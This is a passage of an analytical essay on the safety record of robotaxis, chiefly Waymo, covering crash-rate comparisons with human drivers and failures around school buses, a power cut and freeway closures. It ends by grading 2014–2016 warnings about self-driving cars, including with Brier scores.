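All of this evidence on crash rates concerns Waymo. Teoh and colleagues left out other companies because those companies publish little or no mileage data. An early comparison in San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Baidu's Apollo Go says it has driven over 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, as Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports. In the United States, Tesla redacts almost everything important from its robotaxi crash reports. A good record for Waymo therefore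 does not show that driverless cars in general are safe.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times wanted more independent studies, since so much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners, according to Quartz. Even Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. But Waymo has to report crashes to NHTSA, which fined Cruise for leaving out a crucial fact. Waymo also publishes the files that others need to repeat its calculations. If its injury rate were really as high as that of human drivers, Waymo must have overstated its mileage more than fivefold or concealed hundreds of injury crashes. Deception on that scale is hard to believe, though small errors are quite possible.

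There is more reason to doubt the adjusted benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. The choice of benchmark also changes which city shows the larger reduction. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix, whereas Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) also found the widest gap between robotaxis and human drivers in Phoenix.

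Waymo still has a lower injury rate than human drivers when every choice in the comparison deliberately goes against it. Its own rate, 0.67 per million miles, includes minor injuries that most drivers would never report. That is 55% lower than the overall human rate from Teoh and colleagues, 1.49, with no correction for unreported crashes. The comparison is rough because the periods and areas differ, but it suggests that the benchmark affects the size of Waymo's advantage and not whether there is one. Dropping only the correction for unreported injuries would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%.

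Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a separate result. The five cities it includes get almost no snow, so a decade of driving has not met Cummings's demand for tests in extreme conditions. Denver, where Waymo opened in September 2026, should provide better evidence.

Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so a car could beat the average without being as safe as a careful driver. Kalra and Paddock noted that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If the same share of the 58 expected serious crashes involved alcohol, removing them would leave about 34, still far more than three. Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate. The average driver is the right benchmark for asking what happens to a city when robotaxis replace ordinary cars, while a sober person choosing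 between driving and taking a robotaxi needs the stricter one.

Empty cars also make Waymo's record look better, because they have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes, 31 had nobody inside. But airbags inflate in empty cars too, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, so empty cars can explain only a small part of the difference.

The count leaves out crashes that Waymo's cars may have caused without being touched. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car onto the US 101 freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although it wasn't cleared for freeways. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it, but an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Police data on human drivers follow the same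 rule, but the rule may still favor Waymo, because stopping dead in a freeway lane seems to be a characteristic mistake of driverless cars and is rare among human drivers.

Understanding AI found the same pattern in the reports on 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, another road user hit it in some other way. Most of the Waymos' possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

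Finally, many versions of the software drove the 271.3 million miles, while passengers ride with the latest one. Strigini stressed that inferring safety from past driving assumes that the car and its use stay the same. A new release could be worse than every earlier one, and it would take months for this to show in the average.

### Deaths in crashes with Waymo cars

The most complete public list of fatal crashes involving Waymo cars comes from a Texas injury law firm, which has a business reason to look for them. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) counts three through August 2026.

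| Date and place | What happened | Evidence on fault |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2025, San Francisco | A speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. A passenger in another car died. | Early reports did not blame the Waymo. |
| 14 September 2025, Tempe | A motorcyclist hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot. A second car then struck him. | Police sought a hit-and-run charge against the second driver. That doesn't explain the first impact. |
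| 7 August 2026, Dallas | An SUV hit a pedestrian outside a crosswalk and threw him against an empty Waymo in the opposite lane. | Police gave this as a preliminary account. Waymo reported contact at about 5 mph. |

Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, reported that the San Francisco crash was the country's first fatal one involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. The Dallas crash described in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) began much like Cruise's 2023 crash.

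There may be a fourth, because a crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). That person was driving a car that hit a stopped Waymo at speed, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

From these accounts, Waymo's driving doesn't appear to have been the main cause of any of the deaths. But nobody has published a final finding on fault, and some details come only from the company. The human benchmark includes every fatal crash, whoever was at fault, so a fair comparison has to include all of Waymo's.

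Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately, and a rough calculation supports this. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice RAND's figure, partly because it counts vehicles rather than deaths, and a two-car collision that kills one person involves two vehicles. At 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in two by the end of June. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. The result is compatible with anything from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would have to about 20% more.

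The evidence may be reaching the usual standard of 95% confidence about now. With this benchmark and three fatal crashes, RAND's method requires about 350 million miles to show at that level that the cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have passed that total in mid-November 2026. A fourth fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 415 million. The benchmark is also probably too high for Waymo, because almost half of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, and fewer people die on slow roads. If the true human rate on Waymo's streets is a third lower than the benchmark, the requirement rises to about 530 million miles.

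Indirect evidence gives good reason to expect Waymo's cars to kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, though it is not the direct statistical proof that RAND was writing about. The cars have far fewer of the severe crashes that cause most deaths. They have no driver who could be drunk or texting, and the company designs them to obey speed limits. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

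### Scoring RAND

RAND was right on its central point, that nobody could prove before release that driverless cars would kill fewer people than human drivers. The cars have now driven far more miles than any developer could have driven in private, but the number of deaths is still only borderline informative. RAND also expected that pilot studies would be needed. Waymo's slow expansion from one Phoenix suburb worked rather like one, although the company, not a regulator, mostly set the pace.

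The estimates in years were wrong as forecasts. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, which Kalra and Paddock presented as generous because no test fleet was that large, and the assumption was reasonable in 2016. Readers who took "400 years" to mean that the public would never know were mistaken, because evidence accumulates far faster from a successful product than from a test programme. The warning about deaths also led people to overlook injuries, which Kalra and Paddock had correctly described as much easier to measure. By the time Waymo's cars had driven 7.1 million driverless miles, there was good evidence that they injured fewer people than human drivers would have.

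Cummings used the figure fairly in 2016 against a company whose cars had driven 1.4 million miles. The record since then supports her view of what the evidence could show at the time, but it does not support the suspicion that the cars were in fact more dangerous.

### The promise about human error

Urmson attributed 94% of crashes to human error, a famous figure among supporters of self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock put the share at "more than 90 percent". Such figures made it easy to promise that removing the human driver would prevent about 90% of crashes. In 2015 the consultancy McKinsey forecast that self-driving cars could eventually cut accidents by up to 90%. Urmson promised only a significant reduction in deaths.

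The inference did not account for errors by the machine or by the other drivers who still share the road with it. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that cars whose only advantages were seeing better than people and never becoming incapacitated would prevent about a third of crashes. To prevent most of the rest, developers would also have to make the cars drive more cautiously than people choose to.

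Even so, Waymo's results are closer to the promise than to the pessimistic estimate. The reduction is 95% for serious crashes, 82% for injury crashes by Waymo's count and 68% for reportable crashes by the Institute's. Rear-end and intersection crashes suggest why. A perfect driver can avoid hitting the car ahead but has less control over being hit from behind. Removing only the robotaxi's own mistakes should cut rear-end crashes by about half, and injury crashes of this type fell by 48%. The same reasoning implies a reduction of about half at intersections, but the actual reduction is 96%, so Waymo's cars must be avoiding many crashes that other people's errors would have caused. This doesn't follow from the 94% figure and fits better with the Institute's emphasis on cautious driving.

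Self-driving cars did fail in new ways. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes a car in Austin that lost its front left wheel while driving and skidded to a stop, slightly injuring the passenger. Waymo's traffic violations and recalls also involve mistakes that few human drivers would make. But according to the injury statistics, these new errors have so far caused far fewer injuries than the human errors they replaced.

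The figures per mile also overstate the benefit per trip. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their California miles without a passenger in September 2026. If each mile with a passenger requires almost another mile without one, an 82% reduction per mile becomes roughly 65% per passenger mile, compared with people driving themselves. The comparison with human-driven taxis is more favorable to Waymo, since taxis also drive some miles empty.

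The promise hasn't come true nationally because it depended on driverless cars replacing most human drivers, which hasn't happened. Waymo estimates that it has avoided 841 injury crashes over its whole history, while crashes injure more than two million people in the country each year. Driver assistance did spread widely, but it has not produced similar safety benefits, and a fair comparison does not support Tesla's claims that Autopilot makes driving many times safer. The promise has come roughly true for serious crashes involving one company's cars, on city streets with little snow.

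## Blocked streets, school buses and police orders

Robotaxis have stopped in front of fire engines and driven past school buses many times. Crash statistics leave out the first kind of failure and include the second only if the car hits somebody. Few people discussed such failures around 2015, when test cars still had someone behind the wheel.

### Fire crews in San Francisco

Early one morning in April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a fire pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked garbage truck. An empty Cruise car in that lane stopped for the fire engine but didn't reverse out of the way, as a human driver probably would have. The crew got through only after the garbage truck's driver ran back to move the truck. In January 2023, firefighters broke a window of another Cruise car to keep it from driving over their hoses.

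By August 2023, the fire department had filed 55 reports of such trouble that year. City transport and fire officials documented "dozens of cases" of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and impeding traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. These counts are probably too low because they depend on busy crews writing reports, and they mix brief nuisances with serious delays.

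The city had no power to restrict the cars. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) did have that power, but after hearing the complaints it voted 3–1 on 10 August 2023 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at all hours. Stricter rules came almost three years later. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced that police could now cite a company for its cars' moving violations. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically order the cars out of an area.

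### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars usually did stop, but in the autumn of 2025 some set off again too soon. Waymo explained why in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software had long included a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the road.

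On 22 September a Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, close to students getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) reasoned that Waymo's fleet had very likely done the same thing before, because it was driving two million miles a week. Schools in Austin later documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a student was crossing the street.

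Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. But the violations continued, and Education Week (2026) reported that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January. The NTSB then opened its own investigation.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent the company's remote staff a query about whether the bus had its signals on. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

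In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026). The lack of citations is mildly encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time and police don't see every violation.

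From a yearly one-day count, school-bus officials estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses roughly 40 million times per school year, or about once every 80,000 miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have committed about 25 violations a week in the autumn of 2025. The known number is far lower, but it includes only violations that somebody reported or caught on camera, while the officials ask bus drivers to count every violation they see. Waymo's cars may well have been no worse than human drivers on average.

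### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The cars sometimes also send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, a precaution the company introduced when its fleet was small (Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025)).

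Remote assistants answer questions like this one but do not steer the cars. A company representative told a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo has about 70 of them, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If it had the same number in December, each was responsible for more than 40 cars. That is normally manageable, because cars in different places need help at different times, but during the power cut hundreds of cars had the same problem on the same evening. Most of the figures below come from The Voice of San Francisco, which covered the hearing.

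| Waymo in the power cut | Number |
|---|---|
| Cars that entered the affected area, noon to 11 p.m. | just over 800 |
| Dark signals the cars crossed successfully | more than 7,000 |
| Stoppages | 1,593 |
| Cars that people had to retrieve | at least 63 |
| City calls to Waymo's emergency hotline | 31 |
| Time one city employee spent on hold | 53 minutes |

Even a small excess of questions can cause long waits. Suppose each question takes a minute, so that 70 assistants can answer 70 a minute. If 60 questions arrive every minute, hardly any car waits, but if 80 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait more than four minutes. The waiting cars obstruct the street, and Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each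 one separately.

The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is the number of stoppages, and some cars stopped more than once.

Waymo was slow to give regulators details. At a CPUC conference in January, it admitted to a "small number of instances" of its cars obstructing emergency vehicles, but it would not reveal how many cars had stalled (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Waymo called the number a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for refusing to disclose it. In August, the CPUC approved Waymo's procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

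Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who analysed Cruise's crash, was only partly convincing when he told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo could have staffed for a surge or suspended service sooner, but its engineers had also designed the cars to request help at dark signals. Its remedy included a software change that now lets it notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that the cars don't need to request help, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

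There had already been some warning in June 2022, when, according to Wired, Cruise lost contact with its fleet and nearly 60 cars stopped around San Francisco.

### Closed freeway lanes

On 18 May 2026, months before California acted, some Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones. The company accepted restrictions, paused freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 4,000 cars that might drive past ramp closures (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

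The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In the most prominent case, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates this to 5 November, but these may be the three incidents that Waymo listed under 9 November.

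A day after that case, by Rivers's account, another Waymo came up behind highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. It tried to get around them and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The order was much narrower than the one against Cruise in 2023, since Waymo could keep carrying passengers on city streets. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, its second freeway halt of the year.

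On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where a person is directing traffic. The second followed a collision involving a Waymo that had been obeying an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, which suggests the car moved off once it lost sight of the officer.

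Waymo finished the software update for police directions on 6 November. It still had no fix for closed lanes as of 30 November, so it was keeping its cars off all freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

### One fault in every car

Human drivers make mistakes largely independently of one another. If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of misreading a certain kind of road closure, about ten will misread it, and it is practically impossible that all of them will. If 1,000 robotaxis run a software release with a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes every car misread that closure, the average is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. A fire department that can work around ten badly placed cars cannot work around hundreds.

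The school-bus fault spread this way when a single release put it into about 3,000 cars within weeks, and no car's earlier record could have revealed it. A shared rule can also cause trouble without a coding error. During the power cut, asking for help was sensible for one car but harmful when hundreds did it at once.

Shared software also makes correction faster. Waymo took 12 days to update every car that had the school-bus fault, and no government could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers that quickly. A company can also withdraw its whole fleet from conditions the cars handle badly, as Waymo did with freeways.

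So far, though, the fixes have tended to solve only part of the problem. Waymo's cars passed school buses after the school-bus update and entered closed freeway lanes after the recall for ramp closures. Engineers can fix the failure they have diagnosed, but the software may still fail in a slightly different situation. Expansion makes this harder because the cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for as they spread to new cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

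### Why hacking got more attention

Cummings anticipated part of this. She told the Senate in March 2016 that self-driving cars could not follow a police officer's directions or cope with standing water. Ten years later, Waymo issued a flood-related recall in May and recalled its fleet over police directions in November. Her warning about police only partly fits the November recall, because the car involved did follow the officer's directions until it lost sight of them. She was also describing the limits of the cars of 2016, as a reason to delay them. She did not predict that thousands of cars would go into service with some of these weaknesses, or that they would all stall together.

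Lowy put the warning about standing water and police directions near the top of her Associated Press story, ahead of hacking. But when Senator Markey pressed the witnesses to support mandatory standards, he asked about hacking and privacy.

The difference probably has several causes, though they are hard to test. Hacking involved a deliberate attacker, and only eight months earlier the Jeep demonstration had shown millions of people what an attack would look like. Hacking also had an obvious legal remedy, a minimum security standard. A car that didn't understand a police officer seemed unfinished, and people could reasonably assume that engineers would fix the problem before removing the driver. The harm from such failures is also less visible, since crash counts don't include a patient who waits 40 minutes for an ambulance.

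Nobody could have staged a comparable demonstration of a blocked street in 2015, because Google had only a few dozen test cars and the person behind the wheel could move any car that got stuck.

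## Which warnings came true and which did not

Fortune (2015) argued that nobody can find every error in a program just by using it, and that the tens of millions of lines of code in a self-driving car could hide "dormant errors" with catastrophic results. Software faults of this kind caused some of the later failures, though hardly anyone in 2015 imagined a street full of stalled robotaxis.

The table shows grades for that warning and nine others from 2014 to 2016. Cummings made or shared in six of them, in her 2014 article, in *Testimony of Mary Cummings, PhD* (2016) and at the Senate hearing.

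| Warning | Who and when | Event that would confirm it | Outcome by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers will stop watching driver assistance | Cummings and Ryan, 2014; Urmson, 2016 | Crashes in which an inattentive driver misses a visible hazard | Many, some of them fatal | Right |
| Someone will die | Cummings, 2016 | Any death | Deaths from 2016 onward | Right, but easy |
| A death could set back the whole industry | Cummings and Ryan, 2014; engineers in The Atlantic, 2016 | A general halt or harsh new rules | Uber halted, most rivals carried on | Wrong |
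| Attackers could take over moving cars | Cummings, 2016; FBI, 2016 | A malicious remote takeover | None confirmed | Not so far |
| Criminals could use self-driving cars as weapons | FBI analysts, 2014 | An attack with such a car | None known | Not so far |
| Cars will have to choose whom to kill | Bonnefon and colleagues, 2015 | A crash in which software chose between victims | None documented | Not so far |
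| Test driving cannot prove safety before release | Kalra and Paddock, 2016 | A release without statistical proof about deaths | Waymo's release in 2020 | Right |
| Cars cannot handle bad weather or police gestures | Cummings, 2016 | Failures in those conditions | Waymo recalls over flooding and police directions | Partly right |
| Hidden software errors could be catastrophic | Fortune, 2015 | A severe crash caused by an error that testing missed | Software faults in Tempe and San Francisco | Partly right |
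| Companies will keep safety evidence to themselves | Consumer Watchdog, 2015; Cummings, 2016 | A company withholding facts about a crash | Cruise, 2023 | Right |

"Not so far" means the event could still happen as the number of cars grows. The warning about a setback is rated "wrong" rather than "not so far" because the deaths occurred and no general halt followed.

### Four questions for each warning

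The grades combine the answers to the earlier questions about event, mechanism, scale and exposure.

| Warning | Event | Mechanism | Scale | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive drivers | Yes | As described | As implied | Millions of cars |
| A death | Yes | None named | None named | Ample |
| Industry setback | No | Fear rose, but had little effect | Mostly one company at a time | Several deaths |
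| Remote takeover | No | Shown in tests only | None | Ample for connected cars, small for driverless ones |
| Cars as weapons | No | None | None | Very small |
| Choice of victim | None documented | None | None | Probably too small |
| No proof before release | Yes | As described | True for deaths, less so for injuries | Ample |
| Weather and police | Yes | Partly | Smaller than implied | Little driving in snow |
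| Hidden errors | Yes | Partly | Smaller than implied | Ample |
| Secrecy | Yes | As described | Unknown | Ample |

Some of these answers are close calls. Fortune's examples of hidden errors were accidental coding mistakes, such as division by zero and corrupted variables, and it proposed reading and analysing the code to find them. But Uber's engineers had deliberately designed the software in Tempe to discard a pedestrian's past positions, so someone checking the code for mistakes might have found nothing wrong. Waymo's school-bus fault, which isn't known to have injured anyone, fits the warning better because a change to one part of the software had an unexpected effect elsewhere.

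Cruise is the clearest case of concealment, but whether it is the only one or one of many is unknown because successful concealment leaves no public record.

A lenient grader could also give half credit to the warning of an industry setback. Uber gave up its self-driving division and Cruise closed, which fits a forecast that a serious crash would endanger the company responsible, but Cummings and Ryan forecast a broader backlash.

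### How the forecasters compare

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, did best on the question they knew most about. Drawing on decades of experiments and aircraft accidents, they described the failure step by step. They did worse on public opinion. In one article, Cummings and Ryan were right about the bored driver but wrong about the backlash.

The software engineer Dan Luu found a similar pattern when he checked the records of well-known futurists. The forecasters who did well had deep knowledge of their subject, while those who applied one or two big ideas to everything did badly. Brooks seems to have followed this advice before Luu gave it. He says he nearly included a forecast of Bitcoin's price in his 2018 list but left it out because he knew nothing about the subject.

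Security researchers were right about what an attacker could do, but they mostly didn't predict how often attacks would happen. Other people turned their demonstrations into forecasts. More recently, the NISCG (2026), a European Union group of national cybersecurity authorities, concluded that attackers can get into connected cars by various routes and could take full control remotely. It also worried that a government might force a supplier to hide malicious software in its products. These findings are good reasons to secure the cars, but they don't show how likely an attack is.

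Some security warnings were conditional in a way that nobody could check. In 2014 the law professor Woodrow Hartzog told Fortune that "if you don't get security right, automated cars don't get off the ground". Robotaxis are now in service in more than a dozen American cities, which could mean either that the companies got security right or that they could launch without doing so.

Company executives gave the most precise forecasts and had the worst record. Of the arrival predictions on Brooks's chart, 18 have come due, and all were wrong. If each had had a one-in-five chance of being right, independently of the others, all 18 would have failed less than 2% of the time. The predictions were not independent, because the executives were watching each other and raising money from the same investors, but errors so consistently in one direction suggest more than bad luck. This record does not show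 that the critics were better forecasters in general, because most of them, unlike the executives, did not name years and so were harder to prove wrong. Urmson, who worked for a company but described a result from its own trials, was as accurate about inattentive drivers as Cummings was.

Officials often passed on other people's numbers. A U.S. House of Representatives committee memo (2016) forecast 12 million fully self-driving cars and 18 million partly autonomous ones on the world's roads by 2035. The figures appear to come from the Boston Consulting Group, which had published them as annual sales. It is too early to judge the forecast, but Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide had only about 9,000 vehicles between them in late 2026. Their combined fleet would have to more than double every year for nine years to reach 12 million. Official promises could also be as vague as the warnings. The opening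 statement at the U.S. Senate hearing of November 2016 included the claim that the technology "could save thousands of lives", but gave no date.

The International Transport Forum's warning about truck drivers was much more precise. It included a number, a year and a condition, so readers can check it in 2030.

Newspapers mostly repeated what experts told them, and sometimes changed it, as when the FBI's warning about criminals became one about hackers. The science journalist Martin Robbins was an exception, because he did his own reasoning. On 14 June 2016 he told Guardian readers that "statistically, self-driving cars are about to kill someone", according to TransportXtra's *Self-driving car fatality predicted* (2016). He argued that a fatal accident became more likely as the miles grew, and he included cars that drove only "semi-autonomously". The death he predicted had already happened.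 Joshua Brown had died in his Tesla more than five weeks earlier, but the public didn't learn of it until the end of June.

The groups clearly differed in precision, but it's much harder to say that they differed in skill, because they answered different questions. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* makes the general point that people can look accurate by sticking to easy forecasts. A fair comparison would have asked engineers, psychologists, security researchers and reporters the same questions in 2015, and nobody seems to have done that.

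### Ordinary use, attackers and coincidences

The kind of danger a warning describes predicts its grade better than the kind of forecaster who made it does. Seven of the ten warnings concern problems that could arise in more or less normal use, and six of those came true at least in part. The other three required an attacker or a rare coincidence, and none has come true.

One reason is that some of these dangers had many more chances to occur than others. A driver can stop paying attention on any trip, so with a million cars in use there are many chances for it every day. A hijacking requires someone with the skill, the access and a motive. A car would have to choose between victims only if several unlikely conditions held at once. If there were three, and each held in one emergency in 50, independently of the others, all three would hold in one emergency in 125,000.

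Brooks did well to be sceptical about the trolley problem. In 2018 he predicted that no car with a built-in solution to it would use that solution in an accident before 2050. The prediction has held for almost nine years, but its wording makes it safer than it looks, because a car that faced the dilemma without such a program would not count against him.

The pattern is only weak evidence that attacks are unlikely. Frequent small harms would show up within a decade, but a rare attack on a whole fleet might not.

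### What a probability would have added

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the error in a forecast that has a probability. It is the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. For a forecast that attackers will crash a car by a given date, the possible scores are these:

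| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

No confirmed attack has happened, so someone who said 50% in 2015 would now have a Brier score of 0.25, and someone who said 5% would have 0.0025 (lower is better). The 5% forecaster took a bigger risk, since they would have scored 0.9025 if an attack had happened, while the 50% forecaster would score 0.25 either way. If the true probability of an attack is *q*, the 5% forecaster's expected score is 0.0025 + 0.9*q*, which is better than 0.25 only when *q* is below 27.5%.

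The warnings of 2015 included no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Cummings called a hijacking "feasible", which could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and she could have defended either reading afterwards. Even specialists disagree about what such words mean. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had all agreed on, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

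It is possible to calculate what various attitudes would have scored on the ten warnings, counting the six that came true at least in part as events that happened:

| Attitude in 2015 | Average score |
|---|---|
| 90% for every warning | 0.33 |
| 50% for every warning | 0.25 |
| 10% for every warning | 0.49 |
| 90% for dangers in ordinary use, 10% for the other three | 0.09 |

Believing every warning would have scored worse than taking no position, and dismissing every warning would have scored worse still. Distinguishing the two kinds of danger would have helped a great deal, but that rule is easy to choose in 2026, when the outcomes are known.

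A forecast's score also doesn't measure how useful it is as advice. If a security fix costs $10 million and would prevent a $1 billion attack, it is worth buying whenever the attack is more than 1% likely. A forecaster who puts the chance at 5% therefore gives a good reason to buy it, even though the attack will probably never happen.

### Reasons to doubt the grades

Another grader could reach different results. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions are often said to be 86% accurate, but Luu checked the list of predictions cited for that claim and arrived at 7%. The score also depends on how partial hits are counted. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which comes to 48% on full hits alone or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The ten warnings about cars score 40% on full hits alone, 50% with half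 credit for partial hits and 60% with full credit.

Those figures are not unusual for old forecasts. Eight experts recruited by Richard Albright graded 100 technology forecasts from 1967 and found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived by 2000, according to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Hines, a futurist who regraded the list himself, got much the same result. George Wise's 1976 review covered 18 fields of technology, and the share of correct forecasts ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials, according to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* was more favourable, putting the average accuracy of 1990s forecasts for 2020 at 0.76. All of these forecasts concern inventions, not harms, so they are only a loose guide to how accurate warnings should be.

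Selection is a more serious problem, because people remember some warnings and forget others. Naughton, in *The first self-driving car fatality proves nothing*, pointed out that about 90 people a day died on American roads in 2016, but most of the country heard about only one of the deaths on 7 May, Brown's. People probably remember forecasts selectively too, and those that came true are more likely to be quoted again. Luu admits picking the successful forecasters from memory after every futurist on an independently chosen list had done badly.

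Grading every warning in a single document partly avoids the problem of picking warnings to fit the outcomes. The written testimony by Cummings contains nine fairly distinct warnings about how the cars would fail or how people would misuse them. Four came true at least in part. They concerned bad weather, police gestures, people in the back seat, and people gaming the cars for fun, which San Franciscans later did with traffic cones. Another four concerned false GPS signals, GPS jammers, cheap lasers and hijacking, none of which has caused publicly known harm to a self-driving car in service. The ninth, that privacy would become "a major point of contention", is too vague to grade. The list therefore shows the same split between ordinary use and technical interference, even though nobody picked it with the outcomes in mind. It is still one person's list, however, and people remember it partly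 because she was right about the driver.

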